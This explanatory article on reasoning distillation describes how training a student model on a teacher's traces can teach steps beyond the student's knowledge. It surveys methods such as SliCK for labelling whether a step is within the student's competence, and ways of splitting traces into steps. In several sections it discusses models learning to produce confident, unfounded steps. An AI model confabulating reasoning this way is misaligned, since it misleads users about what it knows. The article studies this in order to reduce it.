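# Measuring whether a reasoning step lies within a model's own competence

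## Why a training trace can ask for more than the student knows

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then train it further on smaller collections for a particular purpose. Often the purpose is to improve the model at problems that take several steps, such as competition mathematics or programming, and a popular method is to train it to imitate worked solutions.

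A trace is a written solution, from the problem to the final answer. It consists of steps, each of them a sentence, a line of algebra or a single inference. In distillation, a model (the student) is trained on traces written by a person or a stronger model (the teacher). *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the teacher writes solutions to a set of problems, the developers discard those whose final answer is wrong, and the student trains on the rest. The student normally trains on only the teacher's text, not the probabilities behind it, because companies rarely release those and different model families split text into different tokens. The teacher can be much larger than the student. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model with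 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as a source of traces for students of about 32 billion.

Discarding wrong answers removes many bad solutions. It leaves open whether this particular student could have written each line of the good ones.

### What the training objective rewards

The further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student's parameters change so that a given text becomes more probable. Let $x$ be the problem, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the trace and $\theta$ the student's parameters. Fine-tuning looks for the $\theta$ that makes the following sum, added up over all the traces in the data, as large as possible:

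$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the log probability of one token given everything before it. It is never above zero, and it is closer to zero when the student assigned the token a higher probability. The sum can be split by step, with each step contributing the log probability of its own tokens given its prefix, meaning the problem and all earlier steps.

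No term in the sum depends on whether the student has any basis for the step. Suppose the student initially gives one step a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of 0.001. Raising the first to 0.9 adds about 0.6 to the sum, while raising the second to 0.5 adds about 6.2. The largest gains therefore come from the text to which the student initially gave the lowest probability. Some of that text is just oddly phrased, but it will usually also include any step that the student had no way of reaching.

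Training can make the second step more probable in two ways. The student may acquire whatever made the step reasonable for the teacher, or it may learn only that teachers tend to write this sort of sentence at such points. The sum rises either way, but in the second case the student is learning to produce confabulated steps, which read like reasoning but aren't based on anything the model knows or has worked out.

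### The argument of Gao and Schulman

Leo Gao set out the worry in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a system to maximize the likelihood of an expert's demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning on traces is a case of it. Gao imagines a demonstrator with more common sense than the model. Such a person seldom needs to ask a question, so the clone learns to ask just as seldom, although it lacks the knowledge that made asking unnecessary. If $h$ stands for the missing knowledge, the clone's distribution over what to write is

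$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from it amounts to guessing a value of $h$ and then writing as if one had observed that value. Gao worried most that nothing in the output shows that a guess took place.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as holding something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to read answers off that graph. If the model is trained to answer that the genre of Star Wars is "sci-fi", and the graph contains that fact, it learns to report what it knows. If it is trained to answer that the spin-off film about Han Solo is called "Solo", and the graph lacks that fact, it learns to answer without knowing the answer, even though the training answer is correct.

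*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) explains that the model may memorize that one pair and answer "Solo" when asked about that film, which is harmless but of little use. But developers want models to generalize, and a thousand such examples all show a specific, plausible title being given as the answer. The model then learns to produce such titles even for films that were not in its training data. Schulman and Goldberg both expected the same problem when a small model is trained on a larger model's output, because the two are unlikely to have learned the same facts.

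The same argument applies to a reasoning step, as a constructed example shows. The problem is to find the remainder of $2^{2026}$ on division by 2027. The teacher correctly writes that 2027 is prime, so the remainder is 1 by Fermat's little theorem. (For a prime $p$ that does not divide $a$, $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by $p$.) The teacher either remembered that 2027 is prime or tried the fourteen primes below 45 outside the trace. Suppose the student can do neither. It can still learn that "is prime" tends to follow a large odd number with no obvious factor when the exponent is one less than the divisor. Given $2^{2020}$ and the divisor 2021, it writes, in the same form as the teacher, that 2021 is prime and the remainder is 1. In fact 2021 is 43 × 47, and the remainder is 661.

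No amount of reasoning will recover the film title from a question that does not contain it, but a model can in principle work out whether 2027 is prime from the problem alone. Gao accounted for this second kind of case with the example of a calculator. A clone that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies will use the calculator too rarely, even though both have the same information.

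A theorem in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) sharpens the distinction. One model served as both teacher and student, but only the teacher saw a reference solution to the problem. The student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. If $z$ is what the student sees and $R$ is what only the teacher sees, the best the student can do is average the teacher's distributions over the possible values of $R$, given $z$. The remaining loss equals the information about $R$ that the teacher's next token carries beyond $z$, and further training of the student cannot remove it. This is Gao's sum in another form. The averaged probabilities may be spread widely, but any one sample from them is a single guess, stated without hedging.

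Hossain and colleagues measured how much the hidden solution helped by cutting off a small student's attempts partway and letting each role, teacher and student, continue them. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the teacher reached the right one 77% of the time and the student 37%. When it had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. The theorem fits the film title example better than the prime number one. If the problem already determines what the teacher knows, as with the prime number, $R$ adds no information and the unavoidable loss is zero, so a student with enough computation could match the teacher exactly. We still have to measure whether a real student can do the necessary work in the space available.

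The shortfall is usually called the *imitation gap*. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, describes an experiment in which giving the teacher hidden information made reasoning models up to 17% worse in relative terms but helped a simpler type of model.

Gao's prediction about copied habits has a fairly direct parallel in chemistry. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counted how often a model's reasoning backtracks. Before training, the student backtracked in every trace, at a rate of 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The teacher's rate was 0.23, and after fine-tuning the student's was 0.27. The teacher had less reason to backtrack because it had seen the recorded product of each reaction, but it was also instructed to write a concise trace, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù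 (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), students instead copied a teacher's long-windedness without learning when the teacher used it.

Gao and Schulman both saw reinforcement learning as at least part of a remedy, because the model trains on its own answers with a score that penalizes confident guessing. But the score usually covers only the final answer. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models this way on knowledge questions and tracked false statements in reasoning that reached a correct answer. On multiple-choice tests, the models' later recall of those statements rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions outside the training set. The models retained the false statements about as well when the reasoning had later retracted them. An unfounded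 step can therefore harm the student even when the student wrote it.

### Early evidence on unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, put the argument to a controlled test in March 2024. Their model, Llama 2 7B, is small and several generations old by now, but the design is still instructive. They reasoned that a model with no useful association between a question and its answer can nonetheless lower its training loss by making what they call a "blind guess", which is the one distribution of answers that does best across all the unfamiliar examples when one ignores the questions:

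$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess is the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples. They predicted that the model would fall back on this guess whenever a test question was also unfamiliar.

The researchers measured unfamiliarity before fine-tuning. For TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they used the log probability of the correct option. They then fine-tuned two models on MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly from A to D. In the other, the answers to familiar questions were spread the same way, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models did well on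 familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's towards half B and half C.

On TriviaQA, a model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were not linked to unfamiliar questions, and its replies did not vary with familiarity.

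This is good causal evidence, because the models differed only in how the examples were labelled. However, it concerns short answers, and Kang and colleagues left open what happens with partly familiar material. Reasoning steps are often partly familiar, because a student may know Fermat's theorem but be unable to tell whether it applies. Kang and colleagues also pointed out that a long answer can't simply be replaced with "I don't know". Someone has to remove only the unfamiliar parts, which takes a lot of work, and the same problem arises at each step of a trace.

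Distillation shows a hint of the same effect. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had answered correctly by majority vote before distillation but got wrong afterwards. It attributes many of the new errors on knowledge questions to overconfidence passed down from the teacher.

### The student may simply learn the step

An obvious objection is that teaching exists to supply what the student lacks. A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay argued that if fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters, it can store the missing fact just as pretraining would, and "Solo" becomes something the model knows.

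In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how reliably a model could already produce them. During fine-tuning, the model eventually learned the unknown facts, but much more slowly than the known ones. The more unknown facts it learned, the more errors it made on other questions.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Their model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points. Penalizing the model for departing from an earlier copy's outputs reduced the drop to about 2 points. They also taught the model facts about invented places, some with names resembling those of real cities and others with random identifiers. A million facts about places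 with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million about places with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If practice at answering questions beyond the model's knowledge caused the drop, both sets should have lowered accuracy about equally. The result is evidence against Schulman's account as an explanation of forgetting, but weaker evidence against it as an explanation of invention. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model could answer beforehand, whereas Schulman was concerned with those it could not.

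For reasoning, the case that students really learn is stronger. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For large $k$, it indicates which problems the model can solve at all. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), found that a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher at every $k$ than the same model before distillation. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), investigated why, using a smaller student. The version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512 attempts. They also trained their own version on a teacher's solutions, using only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256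 attempts. This version did better than the base model with few attempts, but the advantage vanished as the number of attempts increased.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. If they are right, a developer who removed everything beyond the student would remove the part most worth teaching. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the gap is only four of AIME's 30 problems. The DeepSeek student had also trained on 800,000 traces, compared with at most 30,000 for the restricted student. Still, the result is reason enough not to assume that material beyond the student is harmful.

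### Telling the two kinds of step apart

Before training starts, a developer needs a competence label for each step, which is a mark or number that records whether the step is within this student's competence. The developer can't get this label from knowing that the trace is correct. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a correct solution may be of no use to a given student, and tests for this by revealing part of the solution and counting how often the student can finish it.

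Methods for labelling single steps fall into five families. The most direct is to ask the student for the step's content as a separate question, without showing it the rest of the trace. The second gives the student the trace up to that step, samples its next step many times, and counts how often an equivalent of the teacher's step appears. The third uses a verifier, which can be a program, a model or a person, to judge whether the student's steps are correct, or whether the completions that follow from them reach the right answer. The fourth measures the log probability that the student assigns to the teacher's words, which takes less computation because it requires no sampling. The fifth uses a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict from the student's internal activations whether the student has what the step requires.

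## Deciding what "within competence" means and cutting the trace into steps

A student can be competent at a step in several senses, and the labelling methods differ in which one they measure. A short trace makes the differences concrete. The problem is to find the remainder of $7^{100}$ on division by 13, and the teacher writes:

1. By Fermat's little theorem, $7^{12} \equiv 1 \pmod{13}$.
2. $100 = 12 \times 8 + 4$.
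3. So $7^{100} \equiv 7^4 \pmod{13}$.
4. $7^2 \equiv 10$ and $7^4 \equiv 100 \equiv 9 \pmod{13}$.

The notation $a \equiv b \pmod{13}$ means that $a$ and $b$ leave the same remainder on division by 13, so the answer is 9.

Step 1 is mainly recall. The student has to remember the theorem and notice that it applies, because 13 is prime and does not divide 7. Step 2 is arithmetic, although choosing to divide by 12 takes some foresight. Step 3 is an inference from the previous two steps, since $7^{100} = (7^{12})^8 \times 7^4$. Step 4 is arithmetic.

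A student can also get the answer without the theorem. The successive powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 10, 5, 9, 11, 12, 6, 3, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and then the remainders repeat. Since 100 is four more than a multiple of 12, the answer is the fourth entry, 9. A student that works this way may solve the problem every time and never write step 1.

### Seven properties of a step

| Property | What has to hold | What it is good for |
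|---|---|---|
| Correct | The step is true and follows from its prefix | Removing errors from a trace |
| Known in isolation | The student gives the step's content when asked for it as a separate question | Finding missing facts and formulas |
| Derivable in context | Given the prefix, the student writes an equivalent step at or above a stated rate | Deciding whether the student has a basis for the step where it occurs |
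| Recognisable | The student accepts the step when shown it, and rejects plausible wrong versions | Letting the student check steps |
| Usable | Given the step, the student can continue to a correct answer | Choosing hints and partial solutions |
| Expected | The student gives the step's text a high probability | Screening large datasets cheaply |
| Learnable | After training on a few examples, the student writes such steps on new problems | Deciding whether to teach a step the student lacks |

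For reasoning, "derivable in context" is closest to what a competence label should record, because it means the model can produce the step at the point where it will have to during training. The other properties are often easier to measure, and people easily confuse them with this one.

Unlike correctness, competence depends on the student as well as the step. Step 1 is true, but a student that hasn't learned the theorem can reach it only by calculating. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, similarly distinguish correct traces from "reachable" ones, in which the student could plausibly have generated each step itself. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) also warns that a stronger model's solution may rely on reasoning patterns that the target model lacks. Conversely, a student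 that shares its teacher's misconception will reliably reproduce a false step, so a developer has to check correctness separately.

A student may recite Fermat's theorem when asked for it but never think of it when faced with $7^{100}$. Step 3 is the opposite case, since "which small power of 7 is $7^{100}$ congruent to?" is much harder as a separate question than after steps 1 and 2. Separate questions also miss errors that appear only in context, and they suit recall better than inference.

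Recognising a correct step is easier than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as made-up cures for made-up diseases. The models learned to judge whether a stated fact was right before they could supply it, and at some points they judged well above chance but could produce almost none of the answers. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models often accepted both versions. A recognition test therefore needs plausible wrong candidates, because a student that accepts $7^{12} \equiv 1$ may also accept $7^{13} \equiv 1$. Davidson and colleagues treat computation separately, because there the gap arises from checking a solution, which can take less work than finding one. Atmakuru and Goyal, who tested recall with multiple-choice questions, also caution that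 a model that picks a statement from a list may not write it freely.

Sampling can err in the other direction and miss something the student knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by ranking. Let $\Omega$ be the set of pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$ to a question $q$, and let $S$ be a score computed from the model. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order:

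$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

The score can be the probability of the answer or the output of a probe. They found that a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one for 9% of about 1,700 questions, although the model had not written that answer once in 1,000 attempts. A label based on sampling would mark those facts as unknown to the student. Yet training on them may only teach the student to output something it already encodes, which is the harmless case in Schulman's argument.

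A step can be usable without being derivable. A student that doesn't know Fermat's little theorem may still finish the problem easily once it is told that $7^{12} \equiv 1$. But a correct step is not always usable. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten models mathematics problems that each had solved at most once in eight attempts, along with the first 20 to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On the problems common to all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. Some of the openings already contained the answer, and the models often rejected it.

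In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. They gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's solutions to AIME competition problems. When the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the solution had stated the answer, but when they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. However, these models could solve 16 to 46% of the problems unaided, so the text may not have contributed to some of the early successes. Li and Goyal had excluded problems that the weaker model could solve unaided. A test of whether a step is usable should therefore compare the weaker model's success with and without it.

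A model can give a step a high probability because it repeats earlier text. In *The Signal Is in the Steps*, Just, Ko and Jia (2025) followed a solution that gave the number 177 three times. The model assigned the last digit a probability of 16% at the first calculation, 90.4% when the solution checked it and 99.99% in the final answer. In the sentence "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", the probability of the "3" rose from 4.9% to 97.7% on its second appearance. Strange wording, in contrast, gives an easy step a low probability. "A century is eight dozen and four" has the same content as step 2, but few students would write it. The length of a step also affects its score.

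Learnability is the hardest property of a step to establish in advance, because the direct test is to train the student. A few worked examples might teach a student to apply Fermat's theorem to new primes, but not to tell which large numbers are prime. Training loss is poor evidence either way, because in experiments by Davidson and colleagues it could fall steadily through the whole period when the models recognised facts they could not yet produce. The test has to be whether the student writes such steps on problems it has not seen. This test is worth running before discarding material beyond the student, since Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some of that material is worth teaching.

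### Choosing the unit

A trace is continuous text, so someone has to decide where each step ends. *TRACES* (2026) finds no agreed definition of a step. The methods it reviews include splitting at sentences, paragraphs or points of high uncertainty, and asking a model to split the text.

The most common rule is to start a new step at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this rule by citing PRM800K, a large dataset in which people graded solutions split at line breaks, but concedes that researchers have done little to validate it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that 82.2% of paragraphs in its reasoning traces contained a single kind of mental activity, which is some evidence for the rule.

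Splitting at blank lines can also cut one idea in two. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution in which the words introducing an equation form one step and the equation forms the next. If the same happened to step 1, the fragments would be "By Fermat's little theorem, we have:" and "$7^{12} \equiv 1$". The first contains the difficult choice but no claim that a verifier can check, and the second is easy once the theorem has been named. The labels would then mark neither fragment as beyond the student, even if the student could never have thought of the theorem.

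A sentence rule has different faults. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) splits the trace wherever a capital letter follows a punctuation mark, and treats special control tokens as separate units. In the example, steps 2 and 4 begin with a number, so this rule would merge step 1 with step 2 and step 3 with step 4. Merging steps makes them look harder. Suppose a student writes each of the four steps 80% of the time and the threshold for competence is 70%. Each step passes on its own, but if the chances are independent, the student writes each merged unit only 64% of the time, so both units fail.

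For ordinary prose, splitting a trace into sentences instead of paragraphs gives smaller units that more often contain a single kind of activity. In a sample of 100 traces, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* found that switching to sentences raised the share of such units from 73.2% to 89.0%. It also raised the number of units per trace from about 112 to 182, which means more sampling if every unit needs its own samples. Xiong and colleagues report that traces from open reasoning models often exceed 150 steps, separated by blank lines and about 30 tokens each. At 16 samples per step, 150 steps require 2,400 continuations for one trace.

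The remaining option is to have a language model cut the trace into steps. Xiong and colleagues gave a model three rules: each step serves one purpose, its lines form a continuous chain of reasoning, and a new step begins when the solution enters a new phase. They used the results to train two small models to mark the steps in their own solutions, and the smaller model's average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0. Just and colleagues also tried a sentence-based rule before turning to a language model.

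*Reasoning Jury* (2026) rejects this approach for long traces because the boundaries change from one run to the next and the model may alter the text. Altered text is a serious problem for any method that scores log probability, since the score applies only to the exact words. Xiong and colleagues kept only segmentations that reproduced the original text exactly, but that check doesn't stop the boundaries from changing between runs. *Reasoning Jury* instead splits the trace at blank lines that follow sentence-ending punctuation, which would keep "we have:" attached to its equation.

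*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, splitting traces at transition words and merging very short pieces. On 545 traces, 91.5% of its units matched those produced by a language model, and nearly all the others were too coarse. The list of transition words is specific to each model, so a developer would need a new list for each teacher.

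Some boundary errors may do little damage. Zhu and colleagues had a teacher mark where a student's attempt first went wrong, and an audit of 50 traces found 88% of the marks accurate. When they deliberately disturbed the boundaries for 12% of the questions that kept part of the student's attempt, average accuracy after training fell from 80.0% to 79.7% in a single run. But they used the boundaries to choose between whole solutions, based on a score averaged over eight sentences. A label for a single step isn't averaged this way, so a boundary error could affect it more. A developer can measure the risk by segmenting a sample of traces in two ways and counting how many labels change.

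### Plans, corrections and abandoned attempts

Many passages in real traces are neither calculations nor inferences. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) sorts passages by function. Analysis and exploration become less common as a trace goes on, execution dominates the middle, and verification increases towards the end. Tagging each step with its function in a similar way helps, because some competence tests make sense only for certain functions.

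"Let's reduce the exponent first" is neither true nor false, so it contains no claim to verify or to ask about separately. Such remarks should still be kept, although expressions such as "Okay" need no label. Liu and colleagues took sentences written by distilled students and compared the probabilities that the teacher and the original student gave them after the same prefix. Sentences that the teacher favoured much more strongly were most common near the start, where many of them contained analysis of the problem or a plan for solving it. Part of this excess may come from a special opening token that the original student could not produce properly. The natural test for a plan is to sample the student at the point where the plan appears and count how often it chooses the same approach.

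Suppose the teacher writes "$7^2 = 49 \equiv 11$. Wait, $49 - 39 = 10$." As a single step, this ends correctly but contains a false statement, so it is better to label the error and the correction separately. Atmakuru and Goyal's findings on retracted statements suggest that imitating the error may still do harm even though the teacher retracts it, but they used factual questions, and the result may not carry over to arithmetic slips. The correction makes sense only after the error, so the error has to stay in the prefix even if the developer excludes it from the training loss.

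A teacher might also abandon an attempt, for example by listing the remainders 7, 10, 5 and 9 before giving up and turning to Fermat. Those lines are true and probably within the student's competence, but the final answer does not rely on them. They should have their own labels and a mark showing that the attempt was abandoned, so that nobody counts them as evidence of competence at the successful route. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) provides a useful segmentation prompt, which includes instructions to keep repetition, hesitation and side explorations as separate steps without judging them. However, the output is a description of each step, so a developer would have to match the descriptions to the original words before computing a log probability.

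### Why the label depends on the prefix

Let $x$ be the problem and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ the teacher's steps. The rate behind the label "derivable in context" is

$$c_i = P(\text{the student's next step is equivalent to } s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Each step's rate is measured given the problem and the teacher's earlier steps. Dividing 100 by 12 is the obvious next step after step 1, but a student who sees only the problem has no particular reason to do it. The chance that the student follows the teacher's route unaided is roughly the product of the rates. If the rates are 0.02, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, three of the four steps pass a threshold of 0.9, but the student completes the route in fewer than 2% of its attempts.

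Zhu and colleagues also argue that whether a student can reproduce a step depends on the prefix and on whether the student could have generated that prefix itself. They add that the later parts of a teacher's correction receive higher probabilities because the context is already right by then. Just and colleagues measured how much the prefix contributes by scoring the same text with all the preceding steps and with only a few. By the end of a trace, the full prefix raised the log probability by 0.8 to 1.1 per token, which makes tokens between two and three times as probable on average.

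A prefix from another source can also make a step look harder than it is. In a second experiment, Li and Goyal used problems that each of their 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. When they interrupted each model's reasoning with part of its solution to an unrelated problem, average accuracy fell to 74.9%. A teacher's prefix is relevant to the problem, so the loss should usually be smaller. Still, a failure after unfamiliar text is weak evidence that the student cannot do the step.

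Where the prefix stops also matters, because a few more lines can reverse the result. In *Knowing When to Teach* (2026), a teacher model continued a student's faulty solution in Swahili. The teacher recovered the correct answer from positions 600 and 700 in the text, but followed the student's error from position 768. This is one example, chosen as an illustration.

Sampling after the teacher's prefix matches the conditions of fine-tuning, while sampling from the problem alone shows how often the student reaches an equivalent prefix by itself, so both measurements are useful. If the student can derive a step only after a prefix it never reaches by itself, imitating that step is probably harmless, but the student will have little use for it until it also learns what comes before, which in the example is step 1.

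## Asking for a step's content as a separate question

In the simplest test of a step, the developer asks the student for the step's content many times, without the prefix, and counts the right answers. The method comes from research on single facts. Its best-known version is SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman and colleagues devised for their 2024 study of fine-tuning on new knowledge.

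### How SliCK sorts facts

Gekhman and colleagues had more than 80,000 question-answer pairs from EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. They needed to find out which of the answers their model could already give. The model was PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt began with four solved examples of the same kind of question to show the form of an answer, followed by the question itself.

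The choice of examples affected the answer, so the researchers drew ten random sets of four examples. With each set, they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. This produced 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

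Let $P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$ be the probability that model $M$, at temperature $T$, gives the correct answer $a$ to question $q$. The share of right answers among the ten greedy ones estimates it for $T = 0$, and the share among the 160 sampled ones estimates it for $T > 0$. Four categories follow:

| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = 1$ | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
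| MaybeKnown | $0 < P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) < 1$ | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = 0$ and $P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0) > 0$ | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T \ge 0) = 0$ | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Gekhman and colleagues classify a fact as Unknown only if none of the model's 170 answers is right. They reasoned that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact.

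An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Every match is therefore correct, but a non-match may be a correct answer worded differently. In a check of 100 non-matches, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases and four gave the answer at a different level of detail.

Nobody has a list of what a model knows, so the researchers tested the categories indirectly. Their training and test questions had no entities in common, so fine-tuning could not supply the test answers. If the Unknown label was right, a fine-tuned model should still fail the test questions labeled Unknown, and no model tested this way got more than 3.2% of them right. The label also did better than P(True), a score based on asking the model whether a proposed answer is true. When both methods marked the same share of questions as unknown, fine-tuned models correctly answered more of the ones P(True) had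 marked. Using fewer than ten prompts weakened SliCK in the same way. The comparison with P(True) was preliminary, but it suggests that varied prompts are worth the extra computation.

### What the categories showed about training data

To measure the harm from training on Unknown examples, Gekhman and colleagues varied their share of a training set fixed at 6,142 examples. The model learned Unknown examples slowly, so their effect depended on when training stopped. Accuracy on a separate development set usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples before training made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, and models trained with Unknown examples did clearly worse than those trained without them.

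A linear regression summarized the relationship. If $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set, then test accuracy in percent is about

$$36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

The fit was close ($R^2 = 0.86$). By this formula, a model that has learned an entirely Known training set scores 44.2%, and one that has learned an entirely Unknown set scores 28.6%. The pattern also held, with smaller coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0, for kinds of question that did not appear in training, so models that learned more locations of unfamiliar places, for example, tended to make more errors about who founded a company.

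Gekhman and colleagues then trained on one category at a time:

| Training data | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The best training data were MaybeKnown facts, which the model got right under some prompts and wrong under others. Training on them instead of HighlyKnown facts raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown ones. A binary "known" or "unknown" label would hide this difference, as would a threshold that keeps only what the student always produces.

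The researchers also tried replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training set was Unknown, ordinary fine-tuning reached 43.0% accuracy at the best stopping point and fell to 38.8% after 50 passes. With the replaced answers, accuracy stayed at 61.8% on the questions the model chose to answer, which made up 58.7% of all questions at first and 55.6% by the end. The gap between 43.0% and 61.8% is partly due to the model skipping hard questions, so the absence of a later decline is more informative.

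### What the 2026 follow-up changed

The original study used one model. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the central experiment in April 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, with a variant of SliCK that used 20 prompts of three examples each. The harm from Unknown facts appeared in all three models.

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the middle categories, which their main experiments left out. In the smallest model, ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on HighlyKnown test facts and about 21 on MaybeKnown ones. The model answered roughly 16% of WeaklyKnown facts correctly before training and 14% after training on the mixture, but only 4 to 5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. They suggest that practice on easy facts may make weakly known ones harder to retrieve. If so, removing all unknown facts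 from the training data harms recall of weakly known facts, and a test on well-known facts would not show this.

Their largest revision concerns what the Unknown label predicts. Teaching the model facts about invented places had caused far more forgetting when the places had realistic names than when they had random identifiers, although the model knew neither kind of place. In a further experiment, they replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with random characters and taught the model 10,000 facts for each type of name. Accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with fully realistic names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two pieces replaced and 2.1 with random identifiers.

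They explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as a matrix. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has an internal vector $k_x$, and each answer $y$, such as Italy, has an output vector $u_y$. The matrix turns a subject's vector into a score for every possible answer. When training at learning rate $\eta$ teaches the model that a new subject $x_j$ has the answer $a_j$, the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ changes by approximately

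$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

Here $\bar u_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The second factor is the overlap between the two subjects, and when it is near zero, learning the new fact barely affects the old one. Teaching the model that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because it represents both as cities. In this account, the model forgets a fact when the accumulated pushes exceed the right answer's lead over its rivals. MaybeKnown facts presumably start with a smaller lead, which would explain why forgetting affected them more.

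An Unknown label therefore shows that the model lacks something, but the damage from teaching it also depends on what similar knowledge the model already has. The experiments covered only simple facts, so whether this holds for reasoning steps is an open question. If it does, teaching an unfamiliar lemma that resembles many familiar ones might do more damage than teaching an isolated one.

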